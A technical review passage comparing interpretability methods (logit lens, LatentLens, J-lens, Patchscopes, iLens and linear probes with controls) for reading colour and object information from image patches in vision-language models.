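Here $r_i^l$ is the best rank among the four written forms of the correct colour, and $T^-$ contains the forms of the other ten colours. The bracket equals 1 when a competitor ranks lower and 0 otherwise. If the best form of "red" ranks 400th in the vocabulary but 38 of its 40 competitors rank lower, the score is 38/40 = 0.95. A test that checked only the top word would count this case as a failure.

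They averaged this score over the object's patches at each layer. A small classifier then weighted the layers to predict whether the object had a given colour. On the images set aside for choosing between methods, this method reached an ROC-AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A method that started from the same logit-lens scores but used only the colour word's highest probability across all of the object's patches and all layers reached 0.79 for both models.

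When Veikherman and colleagues kept the rank scores but took the highest score among the object's patches instead of the average, the results fell to 0.75 and 0.76, so ranking alone does not explain the improvement. Averaging over many patches seems to matter at least as much as switching from probabilities to ranks. This makes sense if individual readings are noisy, because one stray patch can change a maximum much more than an average.

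Their object test supports the same conclusion. The task was to distinguish the region that contains an object from the rest of the image. Objects have no short list of competing names, so they ranked the object's name against the whole vocabulary. On the images with colour questions, the median over patches gave an ROC-AUC of 0.91 in LLaVA, while the highest probability gave 0.54, barely better than guessing. The low score doesn't necessarily contradict the maps of Jiang and colleagues, which also use probabilities, because a map keeps a separate value for every patch, while a single maximum for the background can come from one misleading patch.

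### Punctuation and articles in late layers

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, found that patches at layers 26 to 28 mostly decoded to punctuation and to words such as "a", "in" and "by", even though these layers are at the end of the network, where the model itself uses the unembedding matrix. They call the cause over-alignment. In their account, training brings patch vectors so close to text vectors that the patches take on general statistical patterns of language, which mask the visual details.

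To remove these patterns, they collected the vectors of words in captions and computed their principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. They then subtracted the part of each patch vector that lies along the first few of these directions:

$$h' = h - \sum_{j=1}^{k}\big((h-m)\cdot u_j\big)\,u_j$$

In this formula, $m$ is the average text vector and $u_j$ is the $j$-th principal component. The correction changed one patch's decoded word from "by" to "refrigerator" and another's from "a" to "doorway". Other patches then decoded to "bench", "deck" and "blue".

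To illustrate with the four-word vocabulary above, suppose that the normalised state of the car-door patch at a later layer is (−1, 1). The scores are now 3 for "the", 1 for "red", −2 for "car" and −3 for "blue", so the lens returns "the". If the first coordinate is the direction that captions share, and $m$ is zero, the correction leaves (0, 1). The scores become 2 for "red", 1 for "the", 1 for "car" and −1 for "blue", so the lens returns "red". The correction only removed a component, so the evidence for "red" was already in the state.

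The function words may be a by-product of next-token prediction. Layers 26 to 28 are the last three in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the two models in the study. Layers this close to the output normally prepare the next token, and commas and articles are among the most common tokens in English. The model may apply the same processing at patch positions, even though nothing uses the result. In that case, the function words would not mean that language had damaged the visual information.

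One of Saini and colleagues' results extends beyond the last layers. They trained linear classifiers to recognise COCO's 80 object categories from the patch vectors, and these performed better after the correction throughout the language model. This suggests that the shared directions make objects harder to read at earlier layers too. However, their evidence for the recovered words is a few patches in each of four photographs, which is too little to tell how often the correction produces the right word.

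### Why a failed reading is weak evidence of absence

For "red" to come first, its score must beat that of every other token. If $x$ is the normalised hidden state and $w_v$ is the unembedding vector of token $v$, this means

$$(w_{\text{red}} - w_v)\cdot x > 0 \quad \text{for every other token } v.$$

The logit lens returns "red" at a patch only if "red" scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary. In LLaVA that means about 32,000 comparisons, all using weights already fixed in the model. A linear probe for red only has to separate red patches from the rest, and it can learn its own weights. A probe can therefore read colour easily at patches where the lens never returns a colour word.

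Two patches in the toy model illustrate this. The red patch has the normalised state (−1, 1), as before, and a blue patch has (−1.4, 0.2). The lens returns "the" at both, with a score of 3 each time. But the score of "red" is 1 at the red patch and −1 at the blue one. Checking whether this score is above zero would distinguish the two patches.

The information may also lie in directions that do not match the unembedding vectors at that layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) provides clear evidence of this in text-only models. In its GPT-Neo-2.7B example, the logit lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21, while a lens with a small amount of training does. The earlier layers contained the information, but in a form that the unembedding matrix could not decode. The paper calls this representational drift, meaning that the same feature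 can be represented differently from one layer to the next.

Vision-language models show a similar gap. Krojer and colleagues found interpretable words for 24% of visual tokens with the logit lens, and for 68% when they compared the tokens' hidden states with those of words in sentences. Both figures are averages over 15 models and all the layers they studied. The second method therefore found meaningful descriptions for many patches that seemed meaningless under the logit lens.

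## Lenses suited to earlier layers

In early layers, the hidden state at a text token mostly identifies that token. By the last layer, it has become a prediction of the next token, so the state at "couch" might predict "potato". The logit lens compares the hidden state at every layer with the vectors the model uses for predictions, so it fits late layers better than early ones.

Krojer and colleagues found a visual version of this mismatch in images containing printed text. At a patch showing the word "couch", the logit lens returned "es" or "potato", which could follow "couch" but don't describe the patch.

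One could train a correction for each layer, as the tuned lens does for text models. Krojer and colleagues trained such corrections on about 1.15 million visual tokens in four of their models. The share of patches with interpretable words rose from 7.1% to 8.9% in one model and fell in the other three, in one case from 34.3% to 25.2%. This may be because a tuned lens learns to reproduce the model's own last-layer prediction, which at an image patch may be only a comma or an article.

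Other methods compare the hidden state with different vectors, or let the model transform it further before reading it.

### Comparing patches with input words

The embedding lens uses the vectors that represent words at the model's input. If token $v$ has the input vector $e_v$, its score is the cosine similarity

$$\cos(h_i^l, e_v)=\frac{h_i^l\cdot e_v}{\lVert h_i^l\rVert\,\lVert e_v\rVert}.$$

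Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. This helps because patch vectors were often ten to a hundred times longer than text vectors in the nine models that Krojer and colleagues built. The lens needs no training and only one matrix multiplication. It is also linear for practical purposes, because dividing by the patch vector's length scales every word's score by the same factor, so the ranking depends only on weighted sums of the hidden state.

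The success of the embedding lens depends heavily on the language model, even at the input, where comparing visual tokens with word vectors seems most natural because the connector places them alongside each other. The nine models combine three language models with three vision encoders. The lens gave interpretable words for 34% to 62% of patches with OLMo, 20% to 50% with Llama 3, and less than 20% with Qwen2. All nine models had the same training data and type of connector, so the language model must account for much of the difference.

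### Comparing patches with words in sentences

LatentLens, proposed by Krojer and colleagues, compares image patches with the hidden states of words in sentences. In "the door of a red car", the state at "car" after layer 8 can contain information from "red" and "door", because attention mixes in earlier words. A patch on a car door also carries information from its surroundings, so it may resemble this state more than it resembles the isolated vocabulary entry for "car".

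The researchers ran 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome through the language model and stored the hidden states from eight layers. To save memory, they kept at most 20 states per vocabulary token at each layer. LatentLens then finds the stored states closest to the patch:

$$\arg\max_{j,\,t,\,m}\ \cos\big(h_i^l,\; r_{j,t}^{m}\big)$$

Here $r_{j,t}^m$ is the state at token $t$ of description $j$ after layer $m$, which need not be the patch's own layer $l$. The method returns the matching words with the phrases they appear in. For a patch on a church tower, one result was "large tower with clocks". Because the method has the whole phrase, it can also join word pieces such as "b", "elf" and "ry" into "belfry", which a vocabulary lens cannot do.

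For each language model, the stored states took about 13 hours to prepare, including two hours on a GPU, and occupy 26 gigabytes. Searching them then takes about 29 milliseconds per image. Keeping a random 1% of the states reduced storage to 250 megabytes and lowered the average share of interpretable patches in three models from 72% to 67%.

Each comparison is as linear as in the embedding lens. However, a word now has many reference vectors and receives the best score among them, so the word's overall readout is not strictly linear. The lens does not process the patch's hidden state any further.

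Krojer and colleagues tested the three lenses on their nine models and six released ones, including LLaVA-1.5-7B. GPT-5 again judged the top five words for each sampled patch, and its judgments matched human ones in 84.4% of the cases checked (a kappa of 0.68). On average, LatentLens gave interpretable words for 68% of visual tokens, compared with 32% for the embedding lens and 24% for the logit lens.

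Among the released models, the average for LatentLens was highest in Molmo-7B-D, an open model related to the OLMo-based ones, at 86%, and lowest in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, at 33% to 35%. In November 2026, the researchers traced these low scores to "hub neighbours", a few stored states that were closest to most patches whatever the image showed. They corrected for this by subtracting the mean from each dimension and dividing by its standard deviation, using separate statistics for patches and text. Afterwards, 50% to 80% of patches were interpretable at every layer studied in these two models and in Qwen2-VL-7B, which showed that the patches did resemble relevant words and that the method of comparison had caused the low scores.

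Two side experiments show that the judge was fairly lenient. After only 100 of 12,000 training steps, when the connector had learned very little, the judge still accepted about 12% of patches. In the other experiment, the researchers trained a connector only for the task of answering whether an object was at the "top" or "bottom" of an image. The judge accepted 38% of its patches, but for the same few generic words, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". The 68% figure is therefore more useful for comparing lenses than for estimating how many patches we can describe accurately.

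The same experiments help explain why patches come to resemble words. CLIP's training on captions does not seem to be necessary, because patches from DINOv2, one of the three vision encoders, were also highly interpretable even though it was trained only on images. Replacing the connector's three layers with a single matrix changed the share of interpretable patches by only 0.2 percentage points, so the connector's complexity hardly mattered either. Training on the top-or-bottom task instead of captions lowered the share by 34 points, and none of the nearest neighbours stayed the same. The text that the connector learns to help the language model produce therefore seems to matter more than whether the vision encoder has been trained on text.

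### Early patches and middle-layer text

LatentLens also shows which layer's text representations a patch most resembles. In the model that combines OLMo with SigLIP, an encoder trained on images and text, most of the closest matches for visual tokens at the input came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the closest matches came from layer 16 regardless of the patch's own layer. In all six released models, early patches also matched text from later layers, which Krojer and colleagues call the Mid-Layer Leap. In most of these models, patches from the middle layers onwards matched text from about their own layer.

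Their explanation is that the vision encoder gives each visual token context from the rest of the image before it enters the language model. A word enters without context, and the first layers add information from the words before it. In the models with a frozen language model, text states quickly lost their resemblance to their own input vectors, with cosine similarity often below 0.4 by layer 4, while patch states often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers.

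This would also explain why the embedding lens can do poorly even at the input. The connector's outputs enter the model where isolated words normally do, but they resemble words the model has already partly processed.

The exact layers are uncertain, however. The stored text states come from layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24 and two near the end, so if a patch matches layer 8, the best layer could be anywhere between 4 and 16. Hub neighbours could also distort the result. If a few hubs come from layer 16, most patches will seem to match layer 16 whatever they contain. The researchers found no systematic sign that a few extreme dimensions dominated the similarities, but that check does not rule out hubs. Repeating the layer comparison after the November correction would show how much of the leap remains.

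### Colour words among the matches

Nouns made up 45% to 50% of the closest words in the nine models. Colour words made up 5% to 6% in early layers and about 3% in late ones, while words for shapes and textures stayed below 1%. But among the words the judge accepted as naming something visible in the marked region, the four most frequent were "black", "white", "gray" and "brown".

The falling share of colour words doesn't necessarily mean that patches lose their colour. Each patch gets only five words, so "sweater" can displace "red" while the evidence for red remains in the hidden state. The counts also leave out colours in the surrounding phrase, so if the closest match is "sweater" in "lady in off-white sweater", it counts as a noun. Krojer and colleagues judged that the phrase described the patch better than the word alone in 64% of 50 accepted examples and was misleading in 8%.

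Visual Genome's descriptions concentrate on objects, which probably raises the share of nouns. A count of colour words does not measure accuracy, because it would include "red" at a blue patch. LatentLens therefore gives good evidence that many early patches have describable content, but much less evidence about how reliably one can read a particular colour.

### The Jacobian lens

A different approach keeps the output words but first translates the hidden state into the form that the last layer uses. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, does this with one matrix per layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the method, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) announced the research.

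Suppose one changes a hidden state at position $t$ very slightly. The last layer's states at that position and at later ones will also change. The Jacobian is the matrix that lists how fast each number in a final state changes with each number in the earlier one. The J-lens averages these matrices over 1,000 prompts and over pairs of positions:

$$J_l=\mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{L}}{\partial h_t^{l}}\right]$$

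Here $L$ is the last layer. The readout for a patch is then

$$p_i^l=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_l\,h_i^l)\big).$$

If $J_l$ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

The four-word vocabulary from the logit-lens example shows what the matrix can correct. The car-door patch had the state (1, 7), which decoded to "red". Suppose that an earlier layer represents the same content with the coordinates swapped, as (7, 1). The logit lens would return "car". But if later layers on average swap the coordinates back, then

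$$J_l=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_l\begin{pmatrix}7\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\7\end{pmatrix},$$

and the J-lens returns "red".

Averaging over prompts separates the model's general tendency to produce a word from how the word is used in one particular sentence. Including later positions matters for images because a patch has no next word of its own and can influence only words that come later in the sequence.

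Apart from the final normalisation, the J-lens is linear. It needs no labels, but it does require computing derivatives once for each model. For a model of LLaVA's width, each layer's matrix has about 17 million entries. Reading a patch then takes one more matrix multiplication than with the logit lens. Researchers also use the resulting word directions to swap concepts inside a model, to test whether the model uses them.

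An average can misrepresent what later layers do with a particular state. Anthropic's researchers found the readouts noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. The average also depends on the prompts. If these contain mainly text, the matrices describe how later layers treat words, which may differ from how those layers treat image patches.

### Letting the model continue

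Patchscopes, a method from 2024, uses the model itself to decode a hidden state. A researcher inserts the state of the car-door patch into a new prompt, in place of a word, and the model continues from there. The prompt might contain a list of repeated words so that the model tends to repeat whatever the inserted state represents. The later layers apply their full nonlinear processing to the inserted state, and the output can in principle be longer than one token. Each hidden state requires a run through the remaining layers with the new prompt.

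The wording of the new prompt and the place where the researcher inserts the state can also change the answer. For example, if the prompt mentions "red", the model may output "red" because of the prompt and not the patch.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues designed iLens, published in November 2026, to keep the nonlinear processing without the new prompt. It takes a hidden state after layer $l$ and runs it through the remaining layers while blocking attention to every other position. The diagonal entries $M_{ii}$ of the attention mask $M$ stay at 0, which lets each position attend to itself, and all other entries become minus infinity.

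When a position can attend only to itself, the softmax gives it a weight of 1, so the queries and keys have no effect and each attention head returns that position's own value vector. The feed-forward networks (MLPs) work as usual.

Starting from $g^l=h_i^l$, iLens computes the following for each remaining layer $m$:

$$u^{m}=g^{m-1}+w_m\,\mathrm{Attn}_m^{\text{self}}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(g^{m-1})\big)$$

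$$g^{m}=u^{m}+w_m\,\mathrm{MLP}_m\big(\mathrm{Norm}(u^{m})\big)$$

After the last layer, it applies the usual final step:

$$p_i^l=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(g^{L})\big)$$

The weights $w_m$ reduce the influence of the last layers, which tend to turn the state into a prediction of the next token:

$$w_m=\begin{cases}1 & m/L\le 0.8\\[2pt] 0.01+0.99\,\dfrac{1-m/L}{0.2} & m/L>0.8\end{cases}$$

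In the 36-layer Qwen3-VL-8B, this leaves layers up to 28 at full weight. Layer 32 has a weight of 0.56, and layer 36 has a weight of 0.01. The best threshold varied between tasks, so Banayeeanzade and colleagues used 0.8 throughout instead of tuning it for each one.

iLens requires no training, but it is slower than a linear lens. To read a patch after each of the first 35 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, one has to compute 35 + 34 + … + 1 = 630 layer updates, compared with 36 in an ordinary run.

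### How the readouts compare on colours and objects

Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared the readouts on CLEVR colours and COCO objects, among other tasks, with 50 samples per task. Their main score is Pass@10, described earlier, which requires the right word to be in the top ten for at least one of the object's visual tokens. They averaged this score over all layers except the last. The table gives the scores as percentages. Show-o2 is a model that can both interpret and generate images.

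| Task and model | Logit lens | Embedding lens | J-lens | Patchscopes | iLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CLEVR colour** | | | | | |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.6 | 3.3 | 10.1 | 17.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.5 | 43.1 | 31.5 | 58.0 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.0 | 4.6 | 36.7 | 29.1 | 66.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 22.4 | 19.4 | 38.0 | 41.3 | 83.0 |
| Show-o2-7B | 11.0 | 47.7 | 45.0 | 53.7 | 88.8 |
| **COCO object** | | | | | |
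| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.8 | 11.1 | 24.4 | 51.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.8 | 35.6 | 64.0 | 80.0 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 35.7 | 4.8 | 66.5 | 53.6 | 73.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 57.1 | 14.2 | 63.4 | 75.4 | 87.3 |
| Show-o2-7B | 24.5 | 39.1 | 65.6 | 88.8 | 96.0 |

iLens has the highest score in every row, but its lead varies. On Qwen3-VL-8B it recovers colours more than three times as often as Patchscopes. On Qwen3.5-9B the two are close, and if the object's name may be among the top twenty words, Patchscopes does better, with 90.7% against 86.9%. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which has no separate vision encoder, iLens scored 28.7% for colour, only slightly above the logit lens at 24.8%. For objects in that model, the gap was much larger, at 66.9% to 31.5%.

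The embedding lens is the least predictable, with colour scores ranging from 3.3% to 47.7%. It scores 43.1% on Qwen3.5-9B but 4.6% on Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model from the same family. iLens scores 66.9% on the same hidden states from the larger model, so they do contain colour information. The J-lens also varies, beating the logit lens on both tasks in four of the five models but doing worse on Qwen3-VL-8B.

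iLens has its largest advantage in early layers. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the right colour first entered iLens's top ten at 18% of the model's depth on average, compared with 81% for the logit lens. This average counts colours that never entered the top ten as 100%.

A Pass@10 of 59.3% does not mean that 59.3% of patches decode to the right colour. An object has many visual tokens, and one success is enough. If each token had a 2% chance of including the right word by accident, and the chances were independent, an object with 30 tokens would pass 45% of the time:

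$$1-(1-0.02)^{30}\approx 0.45$$

iLens assigned a much lower probability to the correct colour, averaging 9.1% across the object's tokens and the layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 1.4% for the logit lens.

Pass@10 is also a weak test for colour because CLEVR uses only eight colours. A readout that listed all eight at every patch would get a perfect score without distinguishing any of them. The instruction to describe the objects' colour, which came before the image, could make a readout more likely to do this. One could check by counting how often a wrong colour, such as "blue" for a red cube, passes the same test. The object scores are less vulnerable because COCO's 80 categories cannot all fit in the top ten.

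### Does iLens find the answer or compute it?

A readout that runs a patch's hidden state through dozens of further layers might compute "red" or "car" along the way, even if the original hidden state represented neither in a form the model could use at its own layer. Setting all the weights $w_m$ to zero turns iLens into the logit lens, so the difference between their scores measures what the extra processing contributes. For colours in Qwen3-VL-8B, it contributes 44.7 of iLens's 59.3 percentage points.

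Banayeeanzade and colleagues reply that no other position can contribute after the chosen layer. Once the hidden state is fixed, the readout does not depend on the rest of the input $x$:

$$p_i^l \perp x \mid h_i^l$$

Any information in the readout about this particular image must therefore have been in the hidden state. iLens also has not learned from examples labelled "red" or "car", so it cannot have memorised the answers as a trained probe might. These points answer the concern about prompts in Patchscopes well. They support the claim that the information is present, the weakest of the four claims about what a patch contains.

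Isolating a patch's hidden state does not show what the later layers do with the information in it. In a grey photograph of a banana, the hidden state may identify the fruit, and the later layers may supply the fact that bananas are yellow. iLens could then return "yellow" even though no other position contributed and nothing in the photograph was yellow. CLEVR avoids this particular error because its cubes can have any colour, but many objects in photographs have typical colours, so "green" at a tree is weaker evidence of visible colour than "red" at a CLEVR cube. Later layers might also infer an object's name, such as "car" from a state that represents only a wheel and some shiny metal.

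It is also unclear whether the model performs the same computation in ordinary use, when patches attend to one another and the last layers run at full strength. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that blocking attention may produce hidden states unlike those in a normal run. They also found that scores often fell when they restored the last layers to full strength. A word that iLens recovers at layer 5 may therefore never appear at that patch when the model answers a question.

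A linear probe on the same hidden states could help distinguish these possibilities. If it can identify the colours of new objects at layer 5, colour was already linearly readable there, and the later layers may only have translated it into a word. If the probe fails where iLens succeeds, the later layers probably did more than translate, although the probe might also have failed because it had too few training examples.

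## Training a probe and checking that it measures the model

A linear probe learns from labelled patches to tell colours or objects apart, so it can find information that matches no word in the vocabulary. However, a high score may reflect what the probe memorised, or what was already obvious in the pixels, rather than anything the language model did. A probe's score therefore means little without suitable controls to compare it with.

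### Fitting a probe

To train a colour probe, a researcher runs labelled photographs through the model and stores the hidden states of their patches after one layer. The model itself stays unchanged. The probe has a weight vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each colour $c$, and a softmax turns its scores into probabilities:

$$p(c \mid h)=\frac{\exp(w_c\cdot h+b_c)}{\sum_{k}\exp(w_k\cdot h+b_k)}$$

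With eleven colours and LLaVA's states of 4,096 numbers, this gives 11 × 4,096 + 11 = 45,067 adjustable numbers. Training chooses them to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid h_i)+\lambda\sum_c\lVert w_c\rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the label of patch $i$ and $N$ is the number of patches. If the probe gives the correct colour a probability of 66%, the patch contributes 0.42 to the sum. At 1%, it contributes 4.6. The second term discourages large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents of the training set.

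If all the weights start at zero and each colour has the same number of patches, the first step of gradient descent moves $w_{\text{red}}$ in the direction of the average red state minus the average of all states. Later steps adjust the weights to correct the probe's remaining errors. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* warns that these adjustments can exploit shortcuts in the training images, so it also tests directions computed from plain averages.

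Researchers usually train a separate probe for every layer, because the direction that represents red may change from one layer to the next. Comparing the probes' scores on the same test photographs shows how readable the colour is at each layer.

The scores must come from photographs that were not used to train the probe. A yes-or-no probe with 4,096 weights and a constant can almost always fit any labels, even random ones, on 4,097 patches. Eight LLaVA photographs contain more patches than that, but a probe trained on them could still easily score 100% on those eight and fail on a ninth.

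### One patch or a whole object

A probe for single patches needs a reliable label for each one, whereas a probe for an object's whole region needs only one label per object. Researchers often average the states in the region first. For a linear probe, this is equivalent to averaging its scores:

$$w\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i\Big)+b=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\,(w\cdot h_i+b)$$

If a car covers 30 patches and their errors are independent, averaging shrinks the error by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. Neighbouring patches share much of their information, so the real gain is smaller. With averaging, though, a good score for the car no longer shows that one can read the colour at any particular patch.

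Averaging over the whole image can hide a small object. The car covers only 30 of LLaVA's 576 patches (5%), so the street and sky dominate the average. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026) suggests this dilution as one reason its probes did worse on image tokens than on text tokens.

The colour probes in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* instead learn how much weight to give each visual token:

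$$\alpha_t=\frac{\exp(h_t\cdot u+a)}{\sum_{s}\exp(h_s\cdot u+a)}$$

The probe gives the most weight to the tokens that lie furthest along the direction $u$ for red, then predicts whether the image contains red. This weighting makes the probe slightly nonlinear. The near-perfect accuracy mentioned earlier is for detecting a colour somewhere in a scene of many shapes, not for naming the colour at every token.

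### The logit lens as a probe with borrowed weights

The logit lens also computes weighted sums. Let $g$ be the learned factors in the final normalisation, $r$ the root mean square of the hidden state, and $w_v$ the unembedding vector of word $v$. The lens gives the word the score

$$\frac{w_v\cdot(g\odot h)}{r}=\frac{(g\odot w_v)\cdot h}{r},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. Because $r$ is the same for every word, it does not affect their order. If each colour name is a single token, choosing the highest-scoring colour is the same as using a linear probe with weights $g\odot w_v$ and no constants. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) makes the same observation about the model's final output, where each row of the unembedding matrix acts as a classifier for one token.

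The weights of the lens come from training the model to predict text. They were never fitted to patches labelled "red", so the lens cannot have memorised the researcher's labels. It can still succeed because the encoder passed the pixel colours along, or because the patch shows an object with a typical colour, so most of the controls below apply to it too.

| Control | What it means if the control does as well as the probe |
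|---|---|
| Probe on raw pixels | The label requires no model at all |
| Arbitrary labels | The probe could have succeeded by memorising |
| Probe on the encoder's output | The property was already readable before the language model |
| Untrained language model | The language model's training made no difference |

Objects in unusual colours provide a further check, because the visible colour and the typical colour then call for different answers.

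### How much the pixels give away

A patch's average colour is a linear function of its pixels, since it only requires adding up the red, green and blue values and dividing by 196. Naming that colour can be linear too. Suppose each colour name has a reference colour $m_c$, such as (255, 0, 0) for red, and the rule is to choose the reference closest to the patch's average $\bar{x}$. The squared distance is

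$$\lVert \bar{x}-m_c\rVert^2=\lVert\bar{x}\rVert^2-2\,m_c\cdot\bar{x}+\lVert m_c\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the same for all colours, so the closest reference is the one with the highest value of $2\,m_c\cdot\bar{x}-\lVert m_c\rVert^2$. This rule has the form of a linear probe. A patch that averages (220, 40, 30) has a squared distance of 3,725 from red and 7,025 from a brown reference at (150, 75, 0), so the rule returns "red".

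High colour accuracy at layer 15 is therefore weak evidence about the language model, because it requires only that the vision encoder preserve colour, a simple property of its input, and that the residual stream carry it forward.

The pixel rule fails on the shaded car door from earlier, whose average colour of (90, 25, 25) is much closer to the brown reference than to red. If a probe on the hidden state returns "red" for this patch and many like it, the state must contain something beyond the patch's own colour, such as information about the lighting or the rest of the car. A study should therefore report the probe's accuracy separately for the patches that the pixel probe gets wrong.

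Unlike colour, an object such as a dog cannot be recognised from a simple weighted sum of pixels. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) compares probes at the input and at later layers in models without a vision encoder, where the first layer's input is still close to raw pixels. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, linear probes on the average visual token identified the concept in the image 8.4% of the time at the input and 95.5% of the time at layer 21. Accuracy rose from 23.5% to 92.6% in EVE and from 9.7% to 91.3% in Fuyu, two other encoder-free models. In these models, the transformer layers made the concepts linearly readable.

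### Arbitrary labels

To find out how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave it a task with arbitrary answers. Their original task was to read each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early text model. For the control, they assigned every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could succeed only by memorising the assignment. The difference between the two accuracies is its selectivity:

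$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, because it could memorise far more. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the control score to 80.6% and barely changed the real one, which was 97.2%. Dropout, the most common way of restraining such probes, did not help consistently.

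Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second was more selective, at 31.4 points against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word itself easier to identify, which helps a probe memorise.

For patches, the closest equivalent would be to assign each kind of object an arbitrary colour. All bananas might be labelled "blue" and all buses "pink", in both the training and the test photographs. A probe that does well on this task must be using object identity, and it could predict the objects' real colours in the same way. Holding out whole kinds of object from training prevents this, because a probe can't learn the arbitrary colour of strawberries from bananas and buses.

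Shuffling the labels separately for every image is a weaker control. A new image's label then has no connection to its contents, so even a probe with a large capacity to memorise should score near chance. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) used shuffled labels with LLaVA-NeXT and reported 10.4% accuracy for object classification from the visual representations. That result helps rule out mistakes such as test labels leaking into training, but it does not measure the probe's capacity to memorise, as Hewitt and Liang's task does.

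A high control score can also come from the representation rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reads information by prompting the model. The method scored 74.48% on an arbitrary part-of-speech task, which made it appear the least selective in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels are unrelated to the representation. In the patch example, if a hidden state clearly identifies bananas, even a simple probe can easily learn "banana means blue".

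### Comparing with the vision encoder

A probe on the encoder's output shows what was readable before the language model began. In the first LLaVA, where the connector is a single matrix $A$ with a constant $d$, a linear probe on the visual token $v=Az+d$ is also a linear probe on the encoder's vector $z$:

$$w\cdot(Az+d)+b=(A^{\top}w)\cdot z+(w\cdot d+b)$$

That connector therefore cannot make anything linearly readable that was not already linearly readable in CLIP's output for the same patch. LLaVA-1.5's connector has a nonlinear step, so it could do this.

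The choice of encoder for this comparison can reverse the conclusion. LLaVA keeps CLIP fixed, but developers of other models continue to train the encoder together with the language model. Chen and colleagues tested three such models, probing the encoder before and after this joint training, as well as the visual tokens in the language model. They used the grey photographs described earlier, so the colour in this table is the object's typical colour. The figures are percent accuracy at the best layer.

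| Model | Probe | Original encoder | Encoder after VLM training | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo | colour | 43.9 | 36.8 | 42.7 |
| Molmo | object | 65.0 | 26.2 | 59.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl | colour | 43.0 | 30.8 | 40.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl | object | 64.4 | 7.0 | 57.5 |
| PaliGemma | colour | 43.3 | 42.9 | 43.2 |
| PaliGemma | object | 73.3 | 71.5 | 69.9 |

mPLUG-Owl's language model seems to raise object accuracy from 7.0% in the retrained encoder to 57.5%, but this is no improvement on the original CLIP. Probes between the encoder and the language model showed that most of the recovery had already happened at the connector's output. The encoder must still have contained information about the objects, since everything downstream depends on its output, but training had put that information into a form that a linear probe could not read. As a further check, Chen and colleagues gave the models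 blank images, and accuracy fell to about the level of always guessing the most common label.

Qwen3-VL also complicates probing by merging four patches into one visual token. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) avoids this by probing the encoder before the merge to predict the colour of each cell in a coloured grid. But its probe has a nonlinear hidden layer, so it tests whether the colour is present, but not whether a linear probe could read it.

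The position of the probe also matters. In a work-in-progress post on the Alignment Forum, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues used a two-billion-parameter LLaVA to classify small images into 100 categories. The vision encoder alone reached an F1 score of 0.85 (1 is perfect) and the full model 0.83, but a linear probe on the marker that follows the image reached only 0.48. The model had more information about the category than a linear probe could read at that position.

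### An untrained language model

To test whether the language model's training contributed to a good probe score in its layers, one can keep the trained encoder and connector, give the language model random weights, and train new probes on its hidden states. The encoder comparison does not show this.

Random layers can preserve much of the information in their input. If an untrained layer only rotated each state $h$ with an orthogonal matrix $Q$, rotating the probe's weights $w$ in the same way would leave its scores unchanged, because $(Qw)\cdot(Qh)=w\cdot h$. Real layers do more than rotate, but the residual stream also carries the original vector forward. If a probe reads colour with 95% accuracy from the random model, the same accuracy on the trained model doesn't show that training made colour readable.

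Researchers first found this problem in text models. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) notes that probes on randomly initialised models do surprisingly well. It recommends measuring how many bits it takes to describe the labels given the hidden states. The description is short when a probe can learn the property from a few examples. Description length separated trained models from random ones much more clearly than accuracy did.

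An untrained model's score also depends on what the probe reads. *Behind the Scene* (2020) examined attention patterns in early vision-and-language models and found that untrained versions scored 50%, no better than guessing, on two yes-or-no tests. There is no reason to expect random weights to direct attention from a word to the matching part of an image, but they can easily pass on a colour that is already in the input.

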